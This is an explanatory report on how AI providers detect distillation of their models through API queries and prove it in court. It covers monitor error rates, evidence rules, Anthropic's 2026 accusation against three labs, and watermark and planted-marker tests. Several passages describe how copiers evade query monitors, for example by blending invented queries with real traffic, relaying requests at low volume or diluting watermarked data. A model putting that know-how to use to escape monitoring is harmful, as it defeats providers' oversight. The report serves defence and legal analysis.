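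of the weeks in which it occurs.

For example, if the honest group appears in 100 of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, π is 10 per cent. A test with α at 1 per cent is allowed ten false alarms in those 1,000 weeks. Even if all ten fall in the 100 weeks with the honest group, the test flags only a tenth of those weeks. It cannot distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the honest group, so it flags only a tenth of the campaign weeks too.

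| How often the honest group appears (π) | Highest possible detection rate when α is 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent or less | 100 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Every week | 1 per cent |

To catch 90 per cent of campaigns when π is 10 per cent, a provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 9 per cent of weeks.

If the bookkeeping firm saves only the answers to its users' real questions, it falls in the last row of the table, where a firm that copies the model is no more likely to set off an alarm than an honest one.

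The provider has a better chance of detecting extraction if the firm adds invented questions to those its users send. If users send 30,000 questions a day and the firm adds 10,000, the invented questions make up a quarter of the total. Liu and colleagues caught every campaign with a share that large, but their copiers' queries often differed in subject from the ordinary ones, and the firm's would not. The provider would also have to compare the firm's traffic with the firm's own earlier traffic, because a bookkeeping product always stands out from general traffic. That comparison wouldn't work if the firm had sent invented questions since the day it opened its account, because all its earlier traffic would contain them too.

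Campaigns that relay real users' requests could be just as hard to detect. Moonshot's relay, described earlier, sent only about six requests per account per day. If relayed traffic has the same pattern as ordinary traffic, no monitor that relies on queries can separate the two. Khilar did not simulate a relay. A relay that mixed several people's conversations in the same account might still look unusual.

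### Copiers who adapt

A copier who knows about a monitor can change their behaviour to avoid detection, but this often makes the copied model worse. When Liu and colleagues tested campaigns designed to evade their detector, detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 84 per cent to between 70 and 78. The copied model's accuracy on its task also fell, from about 76 per cent to 67.

Khilar found a larger loss from evading detection. A small student model that could barely do school mathematics gained 10.4 percentage points on a test after training on answers from an easily detected campaign. Answers from campaigns that escaped every detector gave it at most 4.4 points, or 42 per cent of that gain. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small student model, one test of 400 problems and recorded answers instead of a live model.

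The disadvantage also disappeared for a student model that already had the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions, apparently because it just needed to learn the answer format, and 900 questions produced no further gain. A deployer that wants to adapt the style of a capable open model may need so few answers that no monitor would notice.

Detectors are most vulnerable when their reference data already contain extraction traffic. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when copiers' queries made up 1 per cent of the reference data, detection of windows with a 5 per cent copier share fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent. When copiers' queries made up 5 per cent of the reference data, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows and almost none of those with a 5 per cent copier share, because the latter now matched the reference data. Detection by Khilar's hollowed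 version fell from 98 to 32 per cent when a campaign was already present in the calibration weeks. Both papers recommend keeping trusted older data alongside the continually updated reference, although older data gradually stop resembling current traffic.

### What an alarm means for one account

If very few customers are extracting, most of the accounts flagged by even a detector with low error rates will be innocent. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 are extracting, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 45 extracting accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

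| | Extracting | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | About 1,000 | About 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | About 98,950 | About 98,955 |
| All accounts | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,045 flags, or 4.3 per cent, are correct. The provider flags 22 innocent customers for every copier.

Improving the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only five correct flags, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the provider would flag about 100 innocent accounts, and 31 per cent of all flags would be correct. For nine in ten flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only five accounts, or one in 20,000 innocent accounts.

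Such a low rate is also hard to verify. A provider would need to test about 60,000 independent innocent accounts without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in 20,000. Khilar saw no false alarms in 960 windows from 24 development weeks, but windows from the same week are not independent, so the results show only that the true rate was probably below about 12 per cent.

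The rates in Khilar's first study also differ because they give the share of *weeks* with a false alarm, not the share of accounts falsely flagged. Khilar estimates that the multi-group version would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. Even if it also found all 50 copiers, far more than it achieved at such a low share of copiers, about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

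False flags build up over time. If each innocent account had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flagged each week, about 41 per cent would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same kinds of customers would be flagged repeatedly, especially those that run narrow benchmarks or send large automated jobs.

Khilar cites Anthropic's figure of below 0.1 per cent as the false-alarm rate for account bans, but 许 attributes it to the classifier that blocks attempts to extract hidden reasoning. A mistaken block harms a customer far less than a mistaken ban. Even if the figure did apply to bans, a provider with 100,000 honest accounts could wrongly close nearly 100 of them.

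A provider should therefore not automatically suspend accounts that a statistical monitor flags. In the example, doing so would cut off about 1,000 honest businesses to stop 45 copiers. Khilar likewise recommends using the monitor to select accounts for human review. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing 1,045 accounts would take about 260 hours. If that many alarms came every week, the reviews would require six or seven full-time staff.

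A second check that uses different evidence would shorten the list. If it also flagged 90 per cent of copiers and 1 per cent of innocent accounts, about 40 copiers and 10 innocent accounts would remain, and 80 per cent of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But a check on subject matter and a check on timing could both wrongly flag a company that runs a benchmark from ten of its own accounts.

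Khilar simulated a more active test, in which the provider slows a flagged group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to others. The test detected every campaign that moved work outside the group. But honest teams with backup accounts also triggered it in 82 to 98 per cent of runs, and it took twelve weeks.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but gives the copier more time. Khilar tried a stricter rule that kept the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm at 1 per cent. Under this rule, the basic version typically took three weeks instead of one to flag the simple mathematics campaign. By then the copier's student model would have gained 12.7 points instead of 8.8.

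While a reviewer investigates, the provider can take steps that do little harm if the customer is innocent. It can stop deleting the account's logs where its contracts allow, decline requests for a higher quota and ask the customer what the traffic is for. Unusual queries alone don't justify an immediate suspension, which needs stronger grounds such as a stolen payment card or repeated attempts to expose hidden reasoning.

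## Proving in a dispute who sent the queries and why

A provider can often suspend a customer on a reasonable suspicion of copying, but to win a lawsuit it has to prove what the customer did. In an American civil case, it must show that each part of its claim is more likely true than not. Against the bookkeeping firm, the provider would have to prove that:

1. the log is genuine;
2. the firm sent the queries in it;
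3. the contract bound the firm at the time;
4. the firm had a purpose that the contract forbids;
5. the firm used the answers to train a model; and
6. the provider suffered a loss.

Proof of training depends mainly on the rival model and the firm's own computers. The log is most useful for the first four points.

| What the provider must prove | Records that support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
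| The log is genuine | Times, request numbers, any stored hashes | Whether the software recorded every request correctly |
| The firm sent the queries | Account, API key, network address, payment details | Whether a thief used the key |
| The contract bound the firm | Account, time, and a record of who accepted which version of the terms | Whether that person could commit the firm |
| The purpose was forbidden | Full prompts, settings, end-user identifiers, number of requests | What the firm meant to do with the answers |

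### Whether a court will admit the log

To authenticate a log under Rule 901 of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the provider only has to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the provider claims it is. It can do this by describing the system that records requests and showing that the system produces accurate results. Before December 2017, this usually meant bringing an engineer to court. Rule 902(13) now lets a qualified person certify the system in writing if the other side gets reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, which technicians typically verify by comparing hashes.

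*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, a 2016 article in the law journal *Judicature*, illustrates Rule 902(13) with a web server's log. A company uses the log to show that an attacker's network address connected to its site repeatedly. An inference log is a similar record. The article adds that speculation about tampering is not a sufficient objection, so a provider doesn't need a hash chain to get its log admitted. The chain becomes useful if the customer has real grounds for doubt, such as its own records showing 30,000 requests on a day when the provider's show 60,000.

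AI companies are unusually open to the objection that they fabricated a customer's queries, because their own models could write convincing ones in large numbers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) on evidence fabricated with generative AI. Under the draft, a customer who alleged fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it occurred. The provider would then have to show that the log was more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The committee doesn't think the rule is needed yet. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported having dealt with deepfakes.

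The log must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside the trial and offered to prove what they assert. Machine-recorded metadata isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement. It would probably also qualify as a business record under Rule 803(6), which covers records that a business regularly makes at the time of an event, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Providers bill customers based on this metadata, so they have a strong reason to keep it accurate.

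The text of prompts is harder to admit as a business record. In *USA v. Tony Browne* (2016), a criminal case, the Third Circuit rejected prosecutors' argument that a certificate from Facebook made a defendant's chats admissible in full as business records. Facebook's records could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but Facebook did not verify or rely on what the messages said. Similarly, an API provider doesn't check whether what its customers write in prompts is true.

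However, the provider seldom needs the prompts to be true. The question about the laptop matters because the firm asked it, whatever the correct deduction is. If someone wrote in a prompt that the answer would go into a training set, the provider would want to rely on that statement being true. Hearsay rules don't exclude an opposing party's own statements, but the provider would still have to show that the writer could speak for the firm on that subject.

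Unlike a log, an investigator's report contains a person's conclusions. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because its main use was in litigation. The same objection could apply to a memo in which the provider's analysts conclude that an account belongs to a rival, so the analysts would probably have to testify.

### Who used the key

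In *Browne*, the Facebook account was in the name "Billy Button", so the prosecutors also had to link it to the defendant. He had told the police it was his, victims who had met him identified him, and investigators found at his home the phone used to contact the victims. *Third Circuit Sets Standard for Facebook Chat Evidence* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2016) quotes Judge Krause's warning that "a legitimate account may be accessed by an imposter".

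Anyone who copies an API key can use it. According to KIberblick, Anthropic's September report found that stolen keys most often came from legitimate customers who had accidentally exposed them in public code, app packages or chatbots. The network address can help show whether a thief sent the queries. If 900,000 invented tax questions came from the same server as the bookkeepers' real ones, a thief probably didn't send them. If they came from a country where the firm has no staff, and began the day after a programmer published the key by mistake, the firm has a good defence. The provider's terms make the firm responsible for everything done under its account, but a court might hold it liable for the bill without holding it liable for a thief's plan to build a rival model.

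When the account is in a false name, the provider needs other companies' records to identify the customer. In the United States, it can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records from banks, email services and hosting companies. Each of those companies, and any cloud platform that sold the access, may have to certify its own records.

### Whether the contract applied

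To prove that the contract bound the firm, the provider needs a record of who accepted the terms and when, along with the version in force when the firm sent its queries. Anthropic's current usage policy dates from November 2026, so it would be the wrong version for queries sent in March.

A customer's contract doesn't necessarily cover everything the customer does. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued the data company for collecting public posts. According to Courthouse News, Judge Edward Chen ruled that Meta had to prove Bright Data was logged in when it collected them, which Meta failed to do. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts but said it used them for marketing. *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's finding that the scraping was "unrelated to the purpose of its accounts".

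This problem rarely arises with an API, because every request must carry a key. A similar one can arise when a subsidiary opens the account and its parent company trains the model, because the parent may never have agreed to the provider's terms. The provider would then have to show that the subsidiary acted on the parent's behalf, or sue the subsidiary for helping the parent.

### What the queries were for

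How much the provider must prove about purpose depends on the clause. Under Anthropic's D.4, the provider has to show what the firm intended when it sent the queries. Under OpenAI's restriction on using output, proof of the later training matters more. If the breach is an attempt to bypass a safeguard, the prompt may be sufficient proof.

When a query is an ordinary tax question, the log gives only indirect evidence of the customer's purpose. A sudden run of invented questions covering every chapter of the tax code suggests that someone is building a dataset, but the dataset could be for testing a model rather than training one. Khilar found that legitimate benchmarking triggered the query monitor as often as distillation did.

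The best evidence of purpose is usually in the customer's own messages, project plans and training scripts. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, but the provider generally has to file a complaint first, with enough facts to make its claim plausible. The log's most important use may therefore be to supply those facts, so that the provider can get to discovery and see the customer's files.

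### A detector's score as expert evidence

A jury can understand a list of requests but needs an expert to explain a score of 0.97 from an extraction detector. Under Rule 702, a court can admit an expert's opinion if the side offering it shows that the opinion more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it.

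A customer's lawyer could use the published research to raise many objections to a detector's results. Khilar's tests used consumer chats, so they provide little evidence about the error rate for businesses using an API. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, produced false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks instead of the intended 1 per cent. The similarity in honest users' behaviour also doubled between two periods of the same chat record. An expert would therefore have to show that the detector was accurate for this kind of customer at the time of the queries.

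A provider might try to avoid these questions by submitting the score with a certificate and no expert. The certificate would authenticate the score under Rule 902(13) but would not show that it was reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to address this by applying the tests in Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The May 2026 revision of the draft would ordinarily require an expert and would allow other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances.

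The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would cover most extraction detectors. It would probably not cover the model's logged answers if the provider used them only to show what the customer received. In the accompanying note, the committee suggests that judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A provider that deleted the prompts after 30 days could not run the detector on them again.

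Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose its revised version for another round of public comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body that oversees the committee also took no action in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether this rule and the deepfake rule are necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

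### The English and European approach

English civil courts exclude much less evidence. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, hearsay is admissible and the judge decides how much weight it deserves. A party also accepts that a document is authentic unless it gives notice that it wants the document proved. To find out who was behind a false account, a provider can apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, such as a payment processor, disclose what it knows.

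English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. This presumption came under heavy criticism after courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system. A customer accused on the basis of a provider's log could point to the Horizon cases when asking for records of the logging system's known errors.

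The EU has no common code of civil evidence, but its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification requires courts to presume that a *qualified* electronic time stamp shows the correct time and that the data attached to it has not changed. A time stamp is qualified if it comes from a service that meets the regulation's standards. A provider that had the latest hash of its log stamped this way each night would have to prove these points only if the customer produced evidence against them.

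### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's post refers to breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the company alleged violations of "corporate law". Anthropic said it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the evidence without including any log records.

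| Company | Exchanges | Evidence connecting it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

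Anthropic also relied on correlations between network addresses and, in some cases, on reports from industry partners that had seen the same behaviour. It had "high confidence" in all three attributions. Nobody has tested these grounds in court, where each would raise further questions.

**Network addresses.** If hundreds of accounts use the same addresses, one operator probably runs the accounts, though that operator could be a proxy service with many customers. A court would want to know who rented the addresses at the time and how often unrelated accounts shared them.

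Request metadata that traces accounts to named researchers is potentially the strongest evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say which field identified them. A user name that software inserts automatically is much better evidence than one that anybody could have typed. The court would also ask whether the researchers acted for their employer. Payment by the company or a very large number of requests could help show that they did.

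**Payment methods.** A card used to pay for 200 accounts links them to one another, but not necessarily to DeepSeek. The issuer's records could show who held the card.

Coordinated timing across accounts suggests that one program controlled them. The accounts attributed to MiniMax redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This fits a company that wants training data from the best available model, but honest developers also switch quickly.

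If another provider observed the same campaign, Anthropic would need that provider to supply its own records, and probably a witness, to prove that in court. The court would also need to know whether the provider reached its conclusion independently or after Anthropic shared its suspicions.

Anthropic's evidence of why the queries were sent is the prompts themselves. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to produce versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe from censorship, and to grade answers against a scoring guide, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. A business customer would have little reason to want all of this. A lawyer for DeepSeek could still demand the complete set of prompts to check whether Anthropic had chosen unusual examples.

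The totals would need similar checking. In one case, a proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, so Anthropic would have to explain how it separated the two and which exchanges it attributed to each company.

Anthropic's hardest task might be to show that it had a contract with the companies. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies could argue that they had never been its customers. If their employees opened accounts under false names, Anthropic could argue that the employees bound the companies by accepting the terms. If the companies bought access from a proxy, the contract was with the proxy. Anthropic would then need another claim against the companies, such as that they had knowingly caused the proxy to break its contract.

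If the records are as strong as Anthropic describes, they would probably persuade a civil court that the three companies were behind much of the traffic. Anthropic's post alone would not, because a court can't check a summary for errors.

### From a flag to a probability

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. The previous example assumed that 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts were extracting, so the odds that a randomly chosen account is guilty are 1 to 1,999. The detector flags 90 per cent of guilty accounts and 1 per cent of innocent ones, which makes a flag 90 times likelier under guilt. New odds come from multiplying:

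odds after the flag = (1 / 1,999) × 90 = 90 / 1,999.

That is a probability of about 4 per cent. Now suppose that the account's payment card also appears on an account that the provider has already traced to a rival. Half of guilty accounts have such a match, compared with 1 per cent of innocent accounts, so the match is 50 times likelier under guilt:

odds after both = (90 / 1,999) × 50 = 4,500 / 1,999.

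The probability is now about 69 per cent, which meets the civil standard on this point. To raise the probability above 50 per cent, the payment evidence would have needed to be more than about 22 times likelier if the customer was guilty than if it was not.

The second multiplication assumes that innocent accounts flagged by the detector are no more likely to share a card than other innocent accounts. A reseller could easily make this assumption false. Suppose it serves one copier and several honest businesses, spreads everyone's requests over all its accounts and pays for them with one card. The accounts used by the honest businesses would then both trigger the detector and match the card because they use the same reseller as the copier.

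The detector flags 45 guilty accounts, and 22 or 23 of them would have a payment match. It also flags about 1,000 innocent accounts, and the result depends on how many of those would have a match too.

| Flagged innocent accounts with a payment match | Number of accounts | Payment match likelier under guilt by | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | About 10 | 50 times | 69 per cent |
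| 5 per cent | About 50 | 10 times | 31 per cent |
| 10 per cent | About 100 | 5 times | 18 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 500 | Equally likely | 4 per cent |

A provider that reports both a flag and a shared card may have no more evidence than one that reports only the flag. Similarly, if one proxy service produced all three patterns in Anthropic's evidence from network addresses, payment methods and timing, the three together may be no stronger evidence than one alone.

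The California Supreme Court addressed this mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). A prosecutor had multiplied invented probabilities for features such as a beard and a moustache to get a one in 12 million probability of a chance match. The court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had shown that the features were independent. A provider would likewise need real data on how often its honest customers share payment details.

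The parties can also dispute the starting odds. If the defendant develops AI models, the provider might argue that one in 20 such customers is copying. With the same false-alarm rate, a flag would then raise the probability that the defendant is copying to 83 per cent. But AI developers run benchmarks constantly, which could trigger more false alarms. If the detector flags 30 per cent of honest developers, a copier is only three times as likely to be flagged as one of them, and the probability falls to 14 per cent.

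### A customer with 24 hours to answer

In November 2026, an anonymous Hacker News user complained that Anthropic had given a customer 24 hours to disprove distillation. The complaint is unverified. According to KIberblick, it drew more than 450 points and almost 100 direct replies, but the user didn't post again in the discussion, and Anthropic had not publicly commented by 26 November. Another user in the discussion described a smaller incident, in which Anthropic's system flagged an AI agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was doing harmless work on tax forms.

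Whether or not the story is true, it shows how the burden of proof can shift outside court. A provider that sues must prove that the customer copied its model, but in a dispute over an account, the customer has to persuade the provider. No company can prove in a day that it has never trained a model on Claude's answers, so it can only explain the requests that caused the alarm.

To answer an accusation of model extraction, a customer needs to know which requests are in question. A fair accusation would include the API key, the dates and a few request numbers, none of which would reveal how the detector works. A bookkeeping firm, for example, could then look up those requests and reply that they came from its weekly tax benchmark. If the firm could not find them in its own records, its key might have been stolen.

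KIberblick advises a company to check first whether the usage fits its own operations, and to replace its keys. The company should save its records of the old keys before replacing them, because it may need them to prove the theft. It should also not guess at an explanation to meet the deadline, since the provider could later use a wrong answer against it.

### Records a deployer should keep

KIberblick recommends that deployers use separate keys, keep notes on each test, log the volume of their requests and the process that triggered them, and keep the history of changes to test code. A deployer that wants to be ready for a lawsuit needs somewhat more than this.

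| Record | What it can help to show |
|---|---|
| Each API key's owner, purpose and dates of use | Which team sent the requests, or that none did |
| Each request's number, time and triggering process | That a real user or a scheduled test asked the question |
| Dated versions of test code and benchmark questions | That the tests existed before the accusation |
| Every model the firm has trained, with the source of its data | That the provider's answers did not go into it |
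| Access to saved answers, including copies and exports | That nobody passed the collection to another company |
| Accepted terms, written permissions and support messages | That the provider allowed a particular use |

The firm should make these records as part of its ordinary work so that they can qualify as business records. A spreadsheet compiled after the accusation looks like preparation for a lawsuit. Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the *absence* of an entry from a regularly kept record as evidence that something did not happen. If the firm's job log lists every automated task for two years but none on the night someone used its key to send 40,000 queries, the gap supports its claim that an intruder sent them.

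A provider generally has four years to sue over a written contract in California and six in New York. Lists of API keys and code histories take up little space, so a deployer can easily keep them that long. Keeping the full text of its users' questions for six years is harder to justify, because that text includes details of other people's finances.

### Disclosure, confidentiality and missing logs

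A lawsuit would force both sides to reveal things they would rather keep private. The provider might have to explain its detector, including the thresholds and error rates, and copiers could use that information to avoid detection. It might also have to produce comparison data from uninvolved customers. The bookkeeping firm might have to hand over training scripts, internal messages and prompts containing its clients' incomes.

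American judges can limit who sees such material, for example by restricting it to the other side's lawyers and outside experts. This protects secrets but makes a defence harder for a small firm, whose only engineer may be best able to spot an error in the provider's analysis. In trade secret cases, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive requires courts that restrict access to give it to at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers. Most EU countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so a provider suing there would find it much harder to get a customer's training records.

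A provider that refuses to explain its detector may have to rely on the requests themselves, without the detector's score. It loses little by doing so, because the jury can read the prompts, and a score that nobody may examine carries little weight.

Missing prompt text usually hurts the provider more than the customer, because the provider has the burden of proof. Rule 1006 allows a party to present a summary of records too voluminous to examine in court, such as a chart of a million prompts by subject. But the other side must be able to inspect the originals or copies, which is impossible once the provider has deleted them. Under Rule 1004, a party that lost the originals without bad faith may prove their content in other ways, so an analyst could describe the prompts she read before a routine deletion. The customer's lawyer would then question how many she had read and how she had chosen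 them.

With zero data retention, the provider may have only metadata. It could still prove who sent a million requests, but it would have little evidence of their purpose without the customer's files. Rule 1004 again allows other evidence of the text's content if the customer has the text, knows that the provider will need to prove its content, and fails to produce it.

A deployer that kept no logs is in a better position in court than in a dispute over whether its account should be suspended. In court, the provider has to prove its case, although a jury may wonder why a business kept no record of its largest automated jobs. In a suspension dispute, the deployer has no logs to send the provider, and its product may go offline while it looks for another way to explain the traffic.

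## Proving that logged answers trained another model

Suppose the provider proves that the bookkeeping firm received 900,000 answers to invented tax questions. The firm can reply that it used them only to test its product, and the provider can't refute that from its log. Evidence of training has to come from the rival model or the files used to train it. The provider can check the model for a statistical watermark in its writing, for markers planted in the answers sent to the firm, or for an unusual resemblance to the provider's own model. It can also ask a court to order disclosure of the training data.

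### Watermarks that pass into a student model

A language model often has several equally good options for its next token, such as "deduct" or "claim". A watermark uses a secret key to influence which one is chosen. In one common version, the key and the few preceding tokens determine a "green list" containing a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and the watermark makes tokens on that list slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

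*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student model can learn to write watermarked text, although it stops doing so after fine-tuning on ordinary text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a test for whether a model was trained on another model's answers. If a student was not trained on the watermarked text, each token it writes has a probability γ of being green, meaning one the watermark favors, so the number of green tokens among *N* follows a binomial distribution. The *p*-value is the probability that such a model would produce at least as many green tokens as the tester counted.

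The trace is faint, so the test needs a lot of text. In their tests through an API, the researchers set γ at 25 per cent and *N* at 600,000. With those values, a model that had not been trained on the logged answers would produce about 150,000 green tokens, give or take a few hundred. A count of 151,800, or 25.3 per cent, would arise by chance about once in 25 million tests.

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on datasets with different shares of watermarked text. The table gives the share at which they reported a clear result.

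| Access to the suspect model | Provider kept the answers it gave | Provider did not keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 per cent (*p* below 10⁻³⁰) | 5 per cent (*p* below 10⁻⁵) |
| API only | 1 per cent (*p* below 10⁻¹⁰) | About 10 per cent (*p* below 10⁻⁵) |

The log helps because the watermark is strongest in the passages that the student model learned from. The log is most useful if the provider can narrow the text down to the right account. In one set of tests with access to the student's weights, 5 per cent of the training set was watermarked. The *p*-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on only one in 1,000 of the answers the provider kept, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on one in ten.

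The tester must count each repeated phrase only once and ignore phrases that the student could have copied from the prompt. Without these precautions, the API test falsely implicated models that had never been trained on watermarked text, giving them an average *p* below 10⁻³⁰. A defendant's expert should first check that the tester took both precautions.

### Newer watermark tests

Claude's answers now carry a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes the source of randomness behind the model's choices but not their probabilities. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU AI Act rather than to detect copying. According to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covers text from Anthropic's API and from cloud partners, so a deployer's saved answers would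 usually contain it.

The watermark contains no information about the customer. Traces of it in a rival model would be evidence that the model had learned from Claude's text, but Anthropic would need its log to connect that text to an account. Factual passages also carry less of the watermark, because they leave Claude fewer choices. In the answer about the laptop, for example, "70" is the only correct figure.

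Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *TextSeal* that SynthID and two other watermarks passed into student models trained on only 2,000 to 2,400 worked mathematics answers. Their own TextSeal watermark gave the strongest result, with a *p*-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The researchers had the student models' weights and ran the test on the same answers used in training. A provider could match these conditions only if it obtained the weights through a court and its log still held the answers.

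When the provider can use only the rival's API, the best published test is the one Chang, Elsahar and colleagues developed at Meta in *Watermark Basins* (2026). It compares the provider's real watermark key with 999 decoy keys that the provider never used for its customers.

1. The tester collects the suspect model's answers to 1,900 questions on one subject.
2. The provider's model answers 512 other questions on that subject 1,000 times, once with each key.
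3. For each collection of answers, the tester calculates how training on it would change the weights of a small, unrelated model. The result is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.
4. The tester removes the directions that unwatermarked models have in common, then ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If *m* decoys score at least as high as the real key, then

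*p* = (1 + *m*) / 1,000.

If a model was not trained on the logged answers, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy, so it comes first in about one test in 1,000. With 999 decoys, the test cannot give stronger evidence than this.

Chang and colleagues tried this test on 1,200 student models of 24 designs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it detected 79 per cent of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29 per cent for the 2024 API test. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, it detected 45 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the API test.

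These students had trained entirely on watermarked answers. When watermarked answers made up 10 per cent or less of the training set, the new test did no better than chance. It caught more than nine in ten students only when the share reached about 75 per cent. The 10 per cent figure in the earlier table came from a stronger watermark and a larger training set, so it may not apply to the subtler watermarks that companies now use. A bookkeeping firm that mixed the provider's answers with nine times as much material of its own would probably escape detection by this test.

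Detection also depends on the subject of the test prompts. Students that had trained on mathematics were almost undetectable when the tester used programming questions or ordinary conversation. The provider therefore has to know which subjects the firm copied, which it can learn from logged prompts but not from metadata.

Further fine-tuning on clean reasoning data also reduced detection through the API to roughly chance. But the older test still detected 82 to 97 per cent of those student models at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate when run with access to the weights and the original training answers.

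A provider can also make its watermark easier for students to absorb. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small stand-in model to choose the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. Their test measures *g*, the average probability that the student's next token is green, over *n* passages. An upper limit on the *p*-value is

*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²).

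For example, if γ is 0.25 and *g* is 0.27 over 10,000 passages, *p* is about 0.0003. In a mathematics test, the method achieved a *p* of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green-list watermark that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. Even at 0.01, one innocent model in 100 would look as suspicious.

As Diao and colleagues point out, a watermark can support a legal claim but does not prevent the copying.

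### Markers planted in one account's answers

Publishers have long planted false entries to catch copiers. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them appeared in a competitor's. Their appearance there was good evidence of copying, but the competitor won in the Supreme Court because copyright did not protect the listings.

An AI provider can plant markers without making any answer false. Suppose 40 of the firm's tax questions call for a worked example about an imaginary business. For each answer, the provider picks the business's name at random from a separate list of 20 equally suitable names, and records the list and the chosen name. If a rival model appears later, the provider asks it the same 40 questions and counts how often it uses the planted name. The firm's users lose nothing because the names are arbitrary, so this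 method avoids the main objection to altering a suspected customer's answers.

Unlike Claude's watermark, these markers can identify an account if no other account received the same combination. To use them, the provider needs a log of the full question and answer, and proof that it made the draw before the rival model existed, such as a dated hash of the list.

A marker works only if the student model can reproduce it. Xu and colleagues warn that models often fail to reproduce text they trained on, and sometimes produce sequences that were not in their training data. Models generally memorise a passage more reliably the more often it appears in training. Repetition therefore matters more than the markers' share of the training set, which would be only 0.013 per cent for 40 marked answers in a collection of 300,000 exchanges. To measure its detection rate, a provider would have to train its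 own student models on marked answers and count how many markers they reproduced.

### The probability of a coincidence

If an innocent model matches each marker with probability *p*, the probability that it matches at least *k* of *n* is the binomial tail:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ⁱ*, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

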